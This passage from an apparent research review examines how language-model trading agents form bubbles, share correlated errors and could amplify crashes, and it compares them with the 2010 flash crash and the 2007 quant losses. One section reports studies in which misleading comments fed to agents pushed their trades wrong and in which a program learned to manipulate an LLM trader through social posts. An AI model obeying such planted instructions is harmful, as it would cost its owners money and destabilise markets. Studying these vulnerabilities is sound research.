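Averaged over all models, the price rose above 14 early on and later came back down. Models differed widely, even within a family. Llama 3.1 had the worst bubbles, while Llama 3.3, a newer model of the same size, had almost none. Mixing two models often gave a result between what each produced alone, but in some pairs the bubble-prone model led the other into a bubble too.

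Qwen3-235B, the model behind DX Terminal Pro, stayed close to 14 here, so its rush into FEET doesn't mean it ignores an asset's value when that value is known. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the table is better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current ones would trade.

### From a rising price to more buying

The agents expected recent price changes to continue. Other things equal, after a 10% price rise in the latest period, they raised their forecast of the two-period return by 3.5 percentage points, the five-period return by 4.7 points and the ten-period return by 4.4 points. The ten-period forecasts are the hardest to justify, because the share's underlying value never changes and the market lasts only 20 periods.

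Agents that expect a rise to continue can still be right for a while. When agents offered to buy more shares than others offered to sell, the price tended to rise in the next period, as it had in the human markets of Williams and colleagues. Comparing the gains the agents forecast with the gains that followed would give a rough belief ratio, which would help show whether they overestimated their edge. Ouyang and Sui collected the data for this comparison, but their tables do not include it.

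Henning and colleagues compared forecasts with prices. GPT-3.5 overestimated the current period's price by 2.4 units on average, the other models were off by about 0.3 or less, and people underestimated it by 1.5. For most GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents, the error also varied with the size of the forecast. This would be a sign of overconfidence if high forecasts were too high and low ones too low, but Henning and colleagues don't report the direction of this relationship.

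Ouyang and Sui's agents acted on their forecasts. An agent that expected a 10% higher return in the current period was about 5 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. Ouyang and Sui consider this link much closer than the one found in surveys of human investors, who often barely act on their expectations. They suggest that a model's forecast influences its orders because the model has just written it down and continues from that text. The comparison with people is loose, since the surveys measure how much of a portfolio investors hold in stocks rather than what they buy in one period. If agents do act on their forecasts more than people do, they lack a protection that human investors often have, because an overconfident forecast loses no money unless the investor trades on it.

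Agents also traded more when their forecasts differed more, as Scheinkman and Xiong's model predicts, but disagreement alone explained only about 3% of the variation in trading. Copies of one language model with the same instructions and market data could disagree only because of randomness in their answers and differences in their notes and trades.

### Did the agents know the price was too high?

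Ouyang and Sui had another language model, DeepSeek, read each agent's notes and score them from 0 to 1 for 20 ways of thinking. They then compared periods when the price was above 14 with other periods.

| What the score measures | Change in "lessons" notes | Change in "plans" notes |
|---|---|---|
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | +0.213 | +0.204 |
| Following price trends instead of news | +0.181 | +0.183 |
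| Concern about when others will sell | +0.047 | +0.040 |
| Overconfidence | −0.000 | +0.006 |

Neither change in the overconfidence score is distinguishable from zero. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the agents often knew the share was overpriced and bet on their ability to time the market. That is plausible, since the instructions stated the share's value.

However, the overconfidence result is weak evidence. Ouyang and Sui compared each agent with itself at other times in the same market, so an agent that was overconfident throughout would show no change. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether the models with the worst bubbles were also the most overconfident. They also used DeepSeek to rate overconfidence by how certain the notes sounded, without checking whether the agent's forecasts came true.

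The evidence that agents knowingly speculated has a similar weakness. DeepSeek was given the price relative to the fundamental value when it scored the notes, which may have made it more likely to classify them as speculation. The notes did match the agents' behaviour. An agent whose plans favoured buying was about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer than one whose plans were neutral. But this doesn't prove that the agents traded for the reasons they gave.

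Even if the agents knew the price was too high, they may have been overconfident about selling in time. Buying at a price of 20 can be sensible if an agent has good reason to expect a buyer at 22. But if 20 agents all expect to sell before the price falls, most of them must be wrong, because somebody has to hold the shares when it does. This resembles the debates in which both sides were confident of winning. Copies of one model have even less reason to be confident, since none of them is likely to be quicker than the rest.

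The notes fit this reading because the score for resale plans rose much more than the score for concern about when others would sell, but the two scores may not be comparable. A better test would be to ask each agent, when it buys above 14, for the probability that it will resell at a profit, and then count how often it does.

### Prompts that enlarged or reduced bubbles

Ouyang and Sui also gave all agents in a market an extra instruction that either encouraged or discouraged one of the 20 ways of thinking. Without one, the average price was 17.0. (Their text treats these figures as scores, but scores cannot exceed 1, so they are almost certainly average prices.)

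| Way of thinking | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Following price trends instead of news | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying in order to resell | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating from past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Overconfidence | 17.9 | 16.1 |
| Fear of losses | 14.1 | 16.8 |

Discouraging extrapolation removed about three quarters of the overpricing. Encouraging overconfidence raised the price by 0.9 and discouraging it lowered the price by 0.8, but the margins of error are about 2.5 and 2.0. The true effect of discouraging overconfidence could therefore be zero or as large as the effect of discouraging extrapolation.

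Encouraging fear of losses brought the average price down to almost exactly 14. Economists usually regard this fear as a bias too, so removing biases is not the only way to prevent a bubble. Making agents reluctant to buy at high prices may be enough.

Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require stabilising instructions in commercial trading agents. This would be harder in a real market because the instructions that reduced bubbles directed agents towards a value the experimenters knew, and nobody knows the right value of a technology stock. Users may also want the opposite of stabilising instructions, as did some owners in DXRG's second fleet who chose trend-following strategies.

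In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave GPT-4o agents roles such as value investor, trend-follower or market maker, and the agents kept to these roles even when this lost them money. In two of the simulations, eight agents spent 15 rounds trading a share worth $28. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but stayed far above $28 when it started at $56.

The choice of roles may explain much of that difference. Two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic, none were told to be pessimistic, and no agent could sell short. The shares also had no final buyback to pull the price down. An agent that pays $50 because it was told to be optimistic is not necessarily overconfident.

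### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models are only part of the explanation, because the two models tested in both constant-value studies had much larger errors in one than in the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical error was 0.7 in Henning and colleagues' study and 4.3 in Ouyang and Sui's, while GPT-4o's was 0.9 in the first and 5.3 in the second.

The instructions may explain some of the gap. Henning and colleagues used an example to warn agents that a share trading at 20 in the last round would still bring only 14, and repeated that late buyers might get only that amount. They also limited the range of prices that agents could offer in each round. But Ouyang and Sui stated the share's value outright, which should have made bubbles less likely. Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, so chance could also explain some of the gap.

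A different kind of market produced much larger bubbles. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in groups of six that forecast prices but did not trade. The price followed from the average forecast for the next period:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest, so the fundamental value is 60. Agents earned more the closer their forecasts were to the price, and nothing if they missed by more than 7. If five agents keep forecasting 200 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is 171 and the sixth earns nothing. If the sixth forecasts 192 instead, the price is also 192. In this market, an agent does best by going along with a bubble when the others do, and there is no final buyback in which agents that joined late would lose money.

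Five models formed bubbles, with prices in some cases about 15 times the asset's value. Three models, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, priced the asset at or very near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues suggest that moderately capable models are the most prone to bubbles, because weaker models don't extrapolate strongly enough and stronger ones work out the value. Qwen3-14B, for instance, formed bubbles only when its reasoning mode was on.

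Strong models did not reliably stabilise a mixed market. When six different models forecast together, bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs, although only two of the six produced bubbles in markets of their own copies. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 when grouped with copies of itself, but when grouped with five Qwen3-14B agents, it began to predict their behaviour. It earned 536 points per period, compared with their 388, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following trends, but it earned less than the Qwen agents.

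The studies also define bubbles differently. Ouyang and Sui count any price above the fundamental value as a bubble, whereas Saxena and colleagues require prices above five times that value in at least three periods. Under the stricter rule, prices in the constant-value market would have to exceed 70, far above the typical price even in the Llama 3.1 markets.

Telling the models the asset's value may also make the task easier than real trading. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers and the market price emerges from their trades. Prices approached the level that balances supply and demand more slowly than in human markets, or not at all. Language models can therefore be worse than people at finding a price together, even though they can be better at keeping to a value they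 have been told. When traders share one model, this can also help or harm the whole market, depending on whether the copies are right.

Finally, the models may recognise the experiment. Their training data probably include textbooks and papers that describe it, which could lead a model to give the textbook answer or reproduce the well-known bubble. Saxena and colleagues showed models the instructions and asked them to name the experiment and its main result. Five of the 15 models showed some knowledge, and Gemini 3 Flash referred to the price formula, which the instructions did not include.

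Saxena and colleagues conclude that this knowledge did not drive their main results, since no model knew how high the human bubbles had gone or reproduced them exactly. But of the five models that recognised something, four priced the asset close to 60 on average. These four were also among the stronger models, so it is hard to tell whether they worked out the value or remembered it. An unfamiliar market with new rules would be a better test of how they would trade a real asset.

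The fifth, o3, recognised the experiment and still formed a bubble every time. People who know the experiment can also fail to prevent a bubble. Porter and Smith describe markets in which three graduate students had read the 1988 paper and could sell short. The students helped keep the price near its value when the other traders had some experience. With first-time traders, a bubble formed even though the students had sold as much as the rules allowed by period 11.

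## Simulated markets where many agents make the same error

The bubble experiments put at most 24 trading agents in a market, but Robinhood customers alone have opened over 150,000 accounts for agents. Adding more agents doesn't cancel out correlated errors. If the agents' mistakes were independent, they would mostly cancel out, and a market with thousands of agents would price assets better than a market with a few.

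### Why adding agents does not remove a shared error

Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth. Their errors average zero and have a variance of σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. To find the variance of the average error, add the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, which are each ρσ², and divide by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Each agent's error is in effect the sum of a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and a shared part, with variance ρσ². Averaging the errors of N agents shrinks the private part towards zero because it differs from agent to agent, but leaves the shared part unchanged, however large N becomes, because it is the same for every agent.

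Suppose each agent is typically wrong by $1. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 agents is typically wrong by 10 cents. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.25, the average of 100 agents is typically wrong by 51 cents, and the average of a million by 50 cents. However many of these correlated agents there are, their average is no more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent agents, or four in this case.

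### How alike the models' mistakes are

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated this floor for language models. Seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five responses per model and scenario, then fitted a straight line to predict each model's order from the gap. They treated the rest of the order as "non-corrective", meaning it does not push the price towards the asset's value.

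The variance of the non-corrective part was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. An unlimited number of such models would be only about as good as two independent ones.

More capable models were also more alike. Capability and whether two models came from the same company together explained 47% or 58% of the variation in similarity across the 21 pairs of models, depending on the capability benchmark. Sharing a company had no clear effect, so using models from several companies may do little to reduce correlated errors.

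The link with capability is less certain than the statistical tests suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of them. GPT-5.4 nano also has one of the highest scores on one benchmark and one of the lowest on the other. The strongest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

The non-corrective part includes responses to trends and analysts' views, which are not always mistakes. Two good traders who read the same report may sensibly react in the same way. Averaging five responses also removes some of each model's randomness, so single orders from two agents would probably be less correlated than these averages.

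*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) found even stronger correlation in stock recommendations made in live markets. From February to November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily "buy" and "sell" calls on 24 large stocks, mostly in technology. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% of cases after a fall in the market.

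The correlation between the three models' errors was 0.96, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if they had been independent. The correlation is high mostly because the models rarely produced a "sell" call on these occasions, and programs that always answer "buy" are right and wrong on the same calls. The direction of the shared error matters more here, because agents that acted on these calls would nearly all have been buying, including just before the Nasdaq-100 fell by about 20% in October and November.

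### What overconfidence adds

Ross and colleagues did not measure overconfidence, but their figures allow a rough calculation of its effect. Suppose every agent has a belief ratio of k and, like the overconfident traders in Kyle's model, makes its orders k times as large. The shared error in their orders also becomes k times as large, so its variance grows by a factor of k².

| Agents | Independent errors, k = 1 | Correlated errors, k = 1 | Correlated errors, k = 1.5 |
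|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 | 0.0473 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 | 0.0349 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 | 0.0250 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 | 0.0227 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |

At k = 1.5, the floor is 0.0225, which is higher than the variance of one calibrated agent. The market's average order would therefore have more error with any number of these overconfident agents than with a single calibrated agent. The same is true for any k above about 1.45. If the agents differ in k, the floor depends on their average k, so calibrated agents reduce the effect of overconfident ones but don't remove it.

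Larger orders also correct prices faster when the agents' information is right. If calibrated agents close 20% of the gap between price and value in each round, agents with k = 1.5 close 30%. Five rounds after a $20 jump in value, the price is $6.55 away from the new value with calibrated agents and $3.36 away with overconfident ones.

The overconfident agents also correct their own errors faster. If the shared error is new in each round, the variance of the gap between price and value rises by about 59% at k = 1.5, although the variance of the error in the orders rises by 125%. In that case, whether overconfidence makes prices more accurate overall depends on how often the value changes and how large the errors are. In a market with very little liquidity, the larger orders can push the price past the value. If the orders move the price by more than twice the gap, each overshoot is larger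 than the last.

### Accurate and misleading information

In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, language-model agents traded one asset with noise traders and a market maker for 100 rounds. The asset's value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The agents saw a noisy estimate of this value. In each run, all the agents used the same model, and the researchers varied the share of traders that were agents.

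With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the value when agents replaced more of the noise traders. Noise traders ignore the value, so they are easy to improve on, and the comparison between models is more informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's orders were about 31% larger than Claude Sonnet 4.6's for the same gap between price and value, and its average pricing error was 37% smaller (1.33 compared with 2.10). Claude Haiku 4.5 was between them on both measures. Three models provide only weak evidence, but the results fit the calculation that larger orders correct prices faster.

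These runs do not test the variance formula directly. Changing the share of agents also changes how many traders respond to the value at all, whereas the formula is about adding more agents of the same kind. Ross and colleagues say an experiment that varies the number of agents is still needed.

In another set of runs, every agent received eight comments each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and telling the agent to trade on the lower estimate. An agent that fully believed them would value a share worth $120 at $92 to $96. When all the traders were agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone.

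| Model | Orders in the right direction, neutral comments | Orders in the right direction, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

Volatility rose with the share of agents even when the comments were neutral, but for Haiku and Gemini it rose more steeply when the comments were misleading.

Overconfidence may have contributed to these errors. Eight comments that repeat one claim contain little more information than one, just as eight agents that make the same error are no better than one. An agent that treats the comments as independent sources becomes too sure of the claim. But the comments also gave instructions, which the agents may simply have obeyed.

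Making the agents less aggressive would not have solved the problem. If all agents value a $120 share at $94, they keep selling until the price is near $94, whatever their belief ratio. Overconfidence only makes the price fall faster. The agents' owners lose money because they sell shares worth $120 for as little as $94.

Someone could make money by spreading such comments. In a simulation by Ren and colleagues, a trading program controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate a trader that relied on the feed, and this raised the program's profit by about 50%.

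### Do agents copy each other?

Agents can make the same error without paying attention to each other, as the three models in Zhang's test did. Herding in the narrower sense means following other traders instead of one's own information. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models. The models made more rational decisions than people did and relied mainly on their private information.

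This is more reassuring about copying than about shared errors. Relying on their own information does not make agents' errors independent if most of them read the same news and use similar models.

The models seem more likely to copy an opinion in the text they are given. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave language models 8,868 analyst reports on companies, with the analyst's real rating, a fake rating or no rating. The models tended to follow the ratings they were given. Ross and colleagues' misleading comments worked in a similar way.

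Prompts that encourage herding have mixed effects. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), Qwen agents prompted to herd switched to the majority's trading style on weaker evidence than other Qwen agents did. The same instruction had no consistent effect on the other models.

Herding might also cause frequent but brief disruptions. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of program, none of them language models. Programs that followed the herd caused the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, while those designed to manipulate prices caused the fewest and longest. Ren and colleagues found no study that applies the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, although Barton and colleagues counted mass purchases and sales on DX Terminal Pro.

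### When it pays to be in the minority

Copies of one model can also harm each other by choosing the same side. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tests this with the Minority Game, a simple model of competition in which 11 players choose side A or B at the same time. Players on the less popular side gain a point and the others lose one. Every player knows which side won the last three rounds. If all the players chose by coin toss, each would lose about 0.25 points per round on average, because the losing side is always larger.

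Some players used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest used the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Players using Pro | Pro's average score | Flash-Lite's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

A single Pro player did better than the weaker Flash-Lite players, though the margin of error was large. With two or three Pro players, they had no advantage, and with six they did much worse than the Flash-Lite players. The correlation between Pro players' choices was between 0.16 and 0.25, while Flash-Lite players' choices were almost independent. With 11 Pro players and a correlation of 0.16, the variance of the average choice was 2.6 times what it would be with independent players, as the variance formula predicts.

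If the six Pro players all follow the same rule, they lose whichever side it picks, because they make up a majority of the 11 players and the majority side loses. This can explain their losses without assuming that better knowledge of the crowd played a part. A trader that expects to sell before everyone else faces a similar problem when its rivals run the same model.

Chong and colleagues also gave every player a private random number it could use to vary its choice. This lowered the correlation between Pro players in groups of two and six but did not restore their advantage. The experiment used only one pair of models and at most three runs of each kind, so the share at which the advantage disappears is uncertain.

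### Risk rules that sell at the same time

Ross and colleagues' results suggest that similar models are the main danger. Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, reaches a different conclusion in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. Kohli simulates agents that manage portfolios of 20 large US stocks for many clients. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, but Kohli bases the correlation between their views partly on Ross and colleagues' estimate.

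Each agent forms a view of the 20 stocks and shifts its client's money towards those it prefers. Part of this view is common to all model providers, part is specific to the agent's provider, and part is specific to the client. Agents also apply automatic risk rules every day. Half of them reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. They trade immediately, and because they measure volatility in the same way, many sell on the same day.

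In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. At that concentration, the agents' views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors. Splitting the market among a very large number of small providers would raise that number to only 3.5, because agents from all providers have so much of their view in common.

Kohli measures the danger by how far the agents push the market down over five days, using the fall that only 1% of periods exceed. This fall was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%, but it did not rise when more agents used the same provider. The agents caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by traditional automated advisers, which had the same views but each reviewed portfolios only once a month, on different days.

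This is because agents' views mostly lead them to move money between stocks. An agent that likes one stock buys it and sells another, which has little effect on the market as a whole. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell all their stocks at once.

These sales can also trigger more sales. If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower prices by a further κ%, an initial fall grows to 1/(1 − κ) times its original size, so it doubles if κ is 0.5. But even when Kohli gave every agent risk rules, made price impact proportional to order size and let agents hold 20% of the market, κ was only about 0.06. Most of the damage therefore came from many agents reacting to the same volatility rather than from sales triggering more sales.

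Kohli also made the agents trade more heavily on the same views, which is the closest the model comes to overconfidence. Their typical deviation from a neutral portfolio rose from 0.8% to 3%. In 99% of cases, the agents moved the prices of individual stocks by no more than 4.85%, up from 3.90%. The market-wide measure barely changed, from 1.95% to 1.86%. In this model, overconfidence about particular stocks therefore distorts their prices without causing larger market-wide falls.

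The market-wide figures are imprecise because rare falls are hard to measure with only three or four runs. The 1.95% here and the 1.41% above both come from runs in which agents held 5% of the market, apparently with the same settings.

### Which remedies worked

Kohli compared several remedies in simulations that had the same clients, views and stock returns as the original. The agents held 5% of the market.

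| Remedy | Change in the market-wide fall | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten model providers of equal size | 0% | ±5 |
| More personalised views | +6% | ±3 |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% | ±4 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| Limiting agents' total daily trading | −35% | ±4 |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% | ±6 |
| Spreading trades, limiting them and varying the rules | −63% | ±4 |

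The combination reduced the fall by 63% at no measurable cost to clients. Under 14 alternative assumptions, the reduction ranged from 59% to 70%. The trading limit applied on 14.6% of days when used alone but on only 0.7% in the combination, because the other changes had already prevented most of the rush to sell. Random changes to views failed partly because they made the agents trade far more, which was also expensive for clients.

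The best remedy depends on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the fall by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. When every agent instead sold after a large loss, slower trading reduced it by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedies reduced this effect to 2.5 points, with a wide margin of error. In the 2008 replay, however, agents sold early and bought again before the lowest point, which made the fall 1.5 points shallower.

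These results complicate the advice to protect each agent with automatic sell orders. In DXRG's second fleet, selling after a 2% loss would have improved the average result. But if thousands of agents bought at similar prices and used the same 2% limit, they would all sell at about the same time, even if every agent were perfectly calibrated, because the limit does not depend on the agent's forecast.

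Limits on position size avoid that problem because they restrict purchases instead of forcing sales. In Zhang's data, someone who bought after every "buy" from Claude and never sold would have lost 11.7% of the money invested. With at most five purchases of each stock, the loss would have been 0.8%. Much of that improvement comes from timing, since the limit stopped most purchases long before prices fell in the autumn.

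Kohli also tested warning signs that regulators could monitor. One was an index based on the agents' combined trading, market volatility and price impact. In simulated economies that Kohli had not used to fit the index, it explained 56% of the variation in later market-wide falls, while the concentration of providers explained none. Platforms could supply the combined figures without revealing any client's trades.

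### Why the two models disagree

Ross and colleagues simulated a market with one asset, so agents who share an error all push its price in the same direction. Kohli's agents can shift money between 20 stocks, so a shared error can raise some prices and lower others. Ross and colleagues measure how far the price is from the asset's value, whereas Kohli measures sudden falls.

Kohli's result also depends on how prices respond to orders. In the main version, price impact grows with the square root of the agents' recent net orders. If those net orders are zero, selling half a unit of a stock lowers its price by 0.71. If the agents have recently bought one unit of stock A and sold one unit of stock B, then selling half a unit of each lowers A by 0.29 and B by 0.22, an average of 0.26. Shared views about individual stocks therefore make prices fall less in a market-wide sale in this model. When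 Kohli made price impact proportional to order size, this effect mostly disappeared, but concentration still did not make the falls larger.

Zhang's data suggest that real models' shared errors may be more harmful than those of Kohli's agents. When Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all made a call on the same stock, they nearly always agreed on "buy", so they seldom agreed to sell one stock while buying another. If agents with that bias controlled enough money, they could push up many stocks at once, and if they all switched to selling, those stocks could fall together. The bias varied in strength between models, though, and 27.5% of all DeepSeek's calls were "sell".

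The two studies agree more closely about false information. When Kohli gave every agent the same mistaken pessimism for five days, the market fell by about 1.2% whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones. When the error affected only one provider, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% if it served 10%. Having many providers therefore limits the damage from one faulty model, but not from news that misleads all of them.

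Ross and colleagues also agree with Kohli that switching some agents to another company's model would not solve the main problem. They want regulators to check how similarly different models behave, while Kohli would require platforms to vary their risk rules and spread out large sales. Kohli's model has no independent traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell first because they expect the agents to follow, so the 63% reduction may not carry over to a real market.

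*Project Logos* (2026) could help to settle the disagreement by comparing language models with rule-based programs in the same simulated market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, announced the project in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The agents will manage portfolios under controlled conditions so that researchers can examine what makes their decisions similar. BIS also plans to test whether stress and uncertainty make those decisions more similar, and which interventions change the agents' behaviour.

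## The 2010 flash crash and the rules for halting automated trading

Kohli's simulated agents pushed prices down mainly because their risk rules made many of them sell on the same day. On 6 May 2010, a selling program that ignored prices helped push the real US stock market down within minutes. In *‘Flash Crash’*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) describe this event as the first market crash of the era of automated trading.

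### How the crash unfolded

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated the crash. According to their staff's final report of September 2010, excerpted by TraderPlanet, the main stock indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points but ended the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

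The fall started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth about $55,000. Worries about Greek government debt had made traders nervous, and by 2:30 p.m. outstanding offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a fund company, which TraderPlanet names as Waddell & Reed Financial, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect its stock holdings against further losses. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the regulators' early findings singled out one firm that only sold from 2:32 to 2:51. The table gives the main events from the final report.

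| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders and long-term investors buy. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but their total holdings rise by only about 200. The price falls another 1.7%. |
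| 2:45:28 | Only about $58 million of offers to buy remain. The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:00 | Most stocks trade at normal prices again. |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold only small positions. During the 14 seconds before the pause, they mostly passed the same contracts back and forth, making about 135 trades for each contract they added to their holdings.

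*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It finds that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. They held their usual small positions, which were far too small to absorb that day's selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Even at their largest, the high-frequency traders' holdings covered only about a ninth of the roughly 30,000-contract difference.

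The selling program made this worse because it took high trading volume as a sign that it could sell more. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons. High-frequency traders then pass on each contract the program sells several times before a lasting buyer takes it, and each pass adds to the volume that the program counts. If s is the program's sales per minute and m is the number of passes, sales settle where

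s = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + m)s]

| Passes per contract | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,957 |
| 8 | 4,737 |
| 10 | 90,000 |

With 11 or more passes, sales would keep growing. The real program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, or fewer than 250 a minute.

The trouble then spread to individual stocks. Many automated systems stopped trading because their operators needed to check whether the prices were real. With the usual offers gone, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because the prices were at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

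### Disputes over the cause

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* summarises the official explanation, in which the large sell order started the crash and high-frequency trading amplified it. CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini, disputed that the order started the crash, noting that the program executing the order made less than 9% of the trades while it was running and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program mostly waited for buyers to accept its offers, and blamed high-frequency traders for selling suddenly into a thin market.

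The official figures suggest that the program played a large role in the crash. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. Without those sales, long-term sellers would have sold about 45,000 contracts, fewer than the 50,000 that long-term buyers wanted. This assumes everyone else would have traded the same way, which is doubtful because some of the other sellers were probably reacting to the falling price.

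High-frequency traders' role is harder to judge. In *The Flash Crash*, an earlier version of the same research, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. This is compatible with the later finding that they traded as usual, because selling unwanted contracts within seconds does little harm on a normal day but adds to the selling pressure when many others are selling too.

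In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. But he had switched off the spoofing program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied the order book in detail and concluded that Sarao's orders were unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the large sell order in a fragile market was a better explanation.

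### Was anyone overconfident?

The selling program made no forecasts, so it could not be overconfident about them. The people who set it up may have been too sure that high volume meant high liquidity. The SEC and CFTC staff concluded that volume is an unreliable guide to liquidity when prices are volatile. But nobody has published what the fund company expected the sale to cost, and the company was protecting its holdings rather than trying to profit from an advantage over other traders.

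The high-frequency traders did not behave like overconfident traders either, since they took small positions and closed them quickly. The firms that switched off their systems were unsure whether they could trust their data. That caution was reasonable for each firm, but it removed buyers when sellers most needed them. A trader confident enough to buy E-minis during the worst seconds would have gained about 5% within half an hour.

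Automation and thin liquidity can therefore turn a large order into a crash regardless of what traders believe. Overconfidence could still make the crash worse, because agents whose positions are too large for their edge have more to sell when their automatic stop orders trigger. Like the 2010 program, those orders may sell at almost any price.

### Crowded positions in 2007 and leverage in 2025

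In August 2007, many quantitative funds, which choose stocks by computer, lost money at the same time. Khandani and Lo reconstructed the event in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* by simulating a simple quantitative strategy, which bought stocks that had recently done worse than average and sold short those that had done better.

| Day | Return without leverage | Return with $4 bought and $4 sold short per $1 of capital |
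|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A leveraged fund that held its positions until Friday evening would have lost about 7% over the four days, while one forced to close them on Thursday would have lost about 25%. Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to at least one large fund selling quickly to raise cash or reduce its leverage, which pushed prices against every fund with similar positions. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a halt triggered by a fall in the whole market would not have helped.

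A remark by Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, is some evidence of overconfidence. He told the *Financial Times* that the bank's funds had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the normal distribution, even one such move would be practically impossible in the lifetime of the universe. A model that makes these moves so improbable is badly overconfident about risk. Viniar may have been exaggerating, though, and the funds would have lost money on crowded positions even with a better model.

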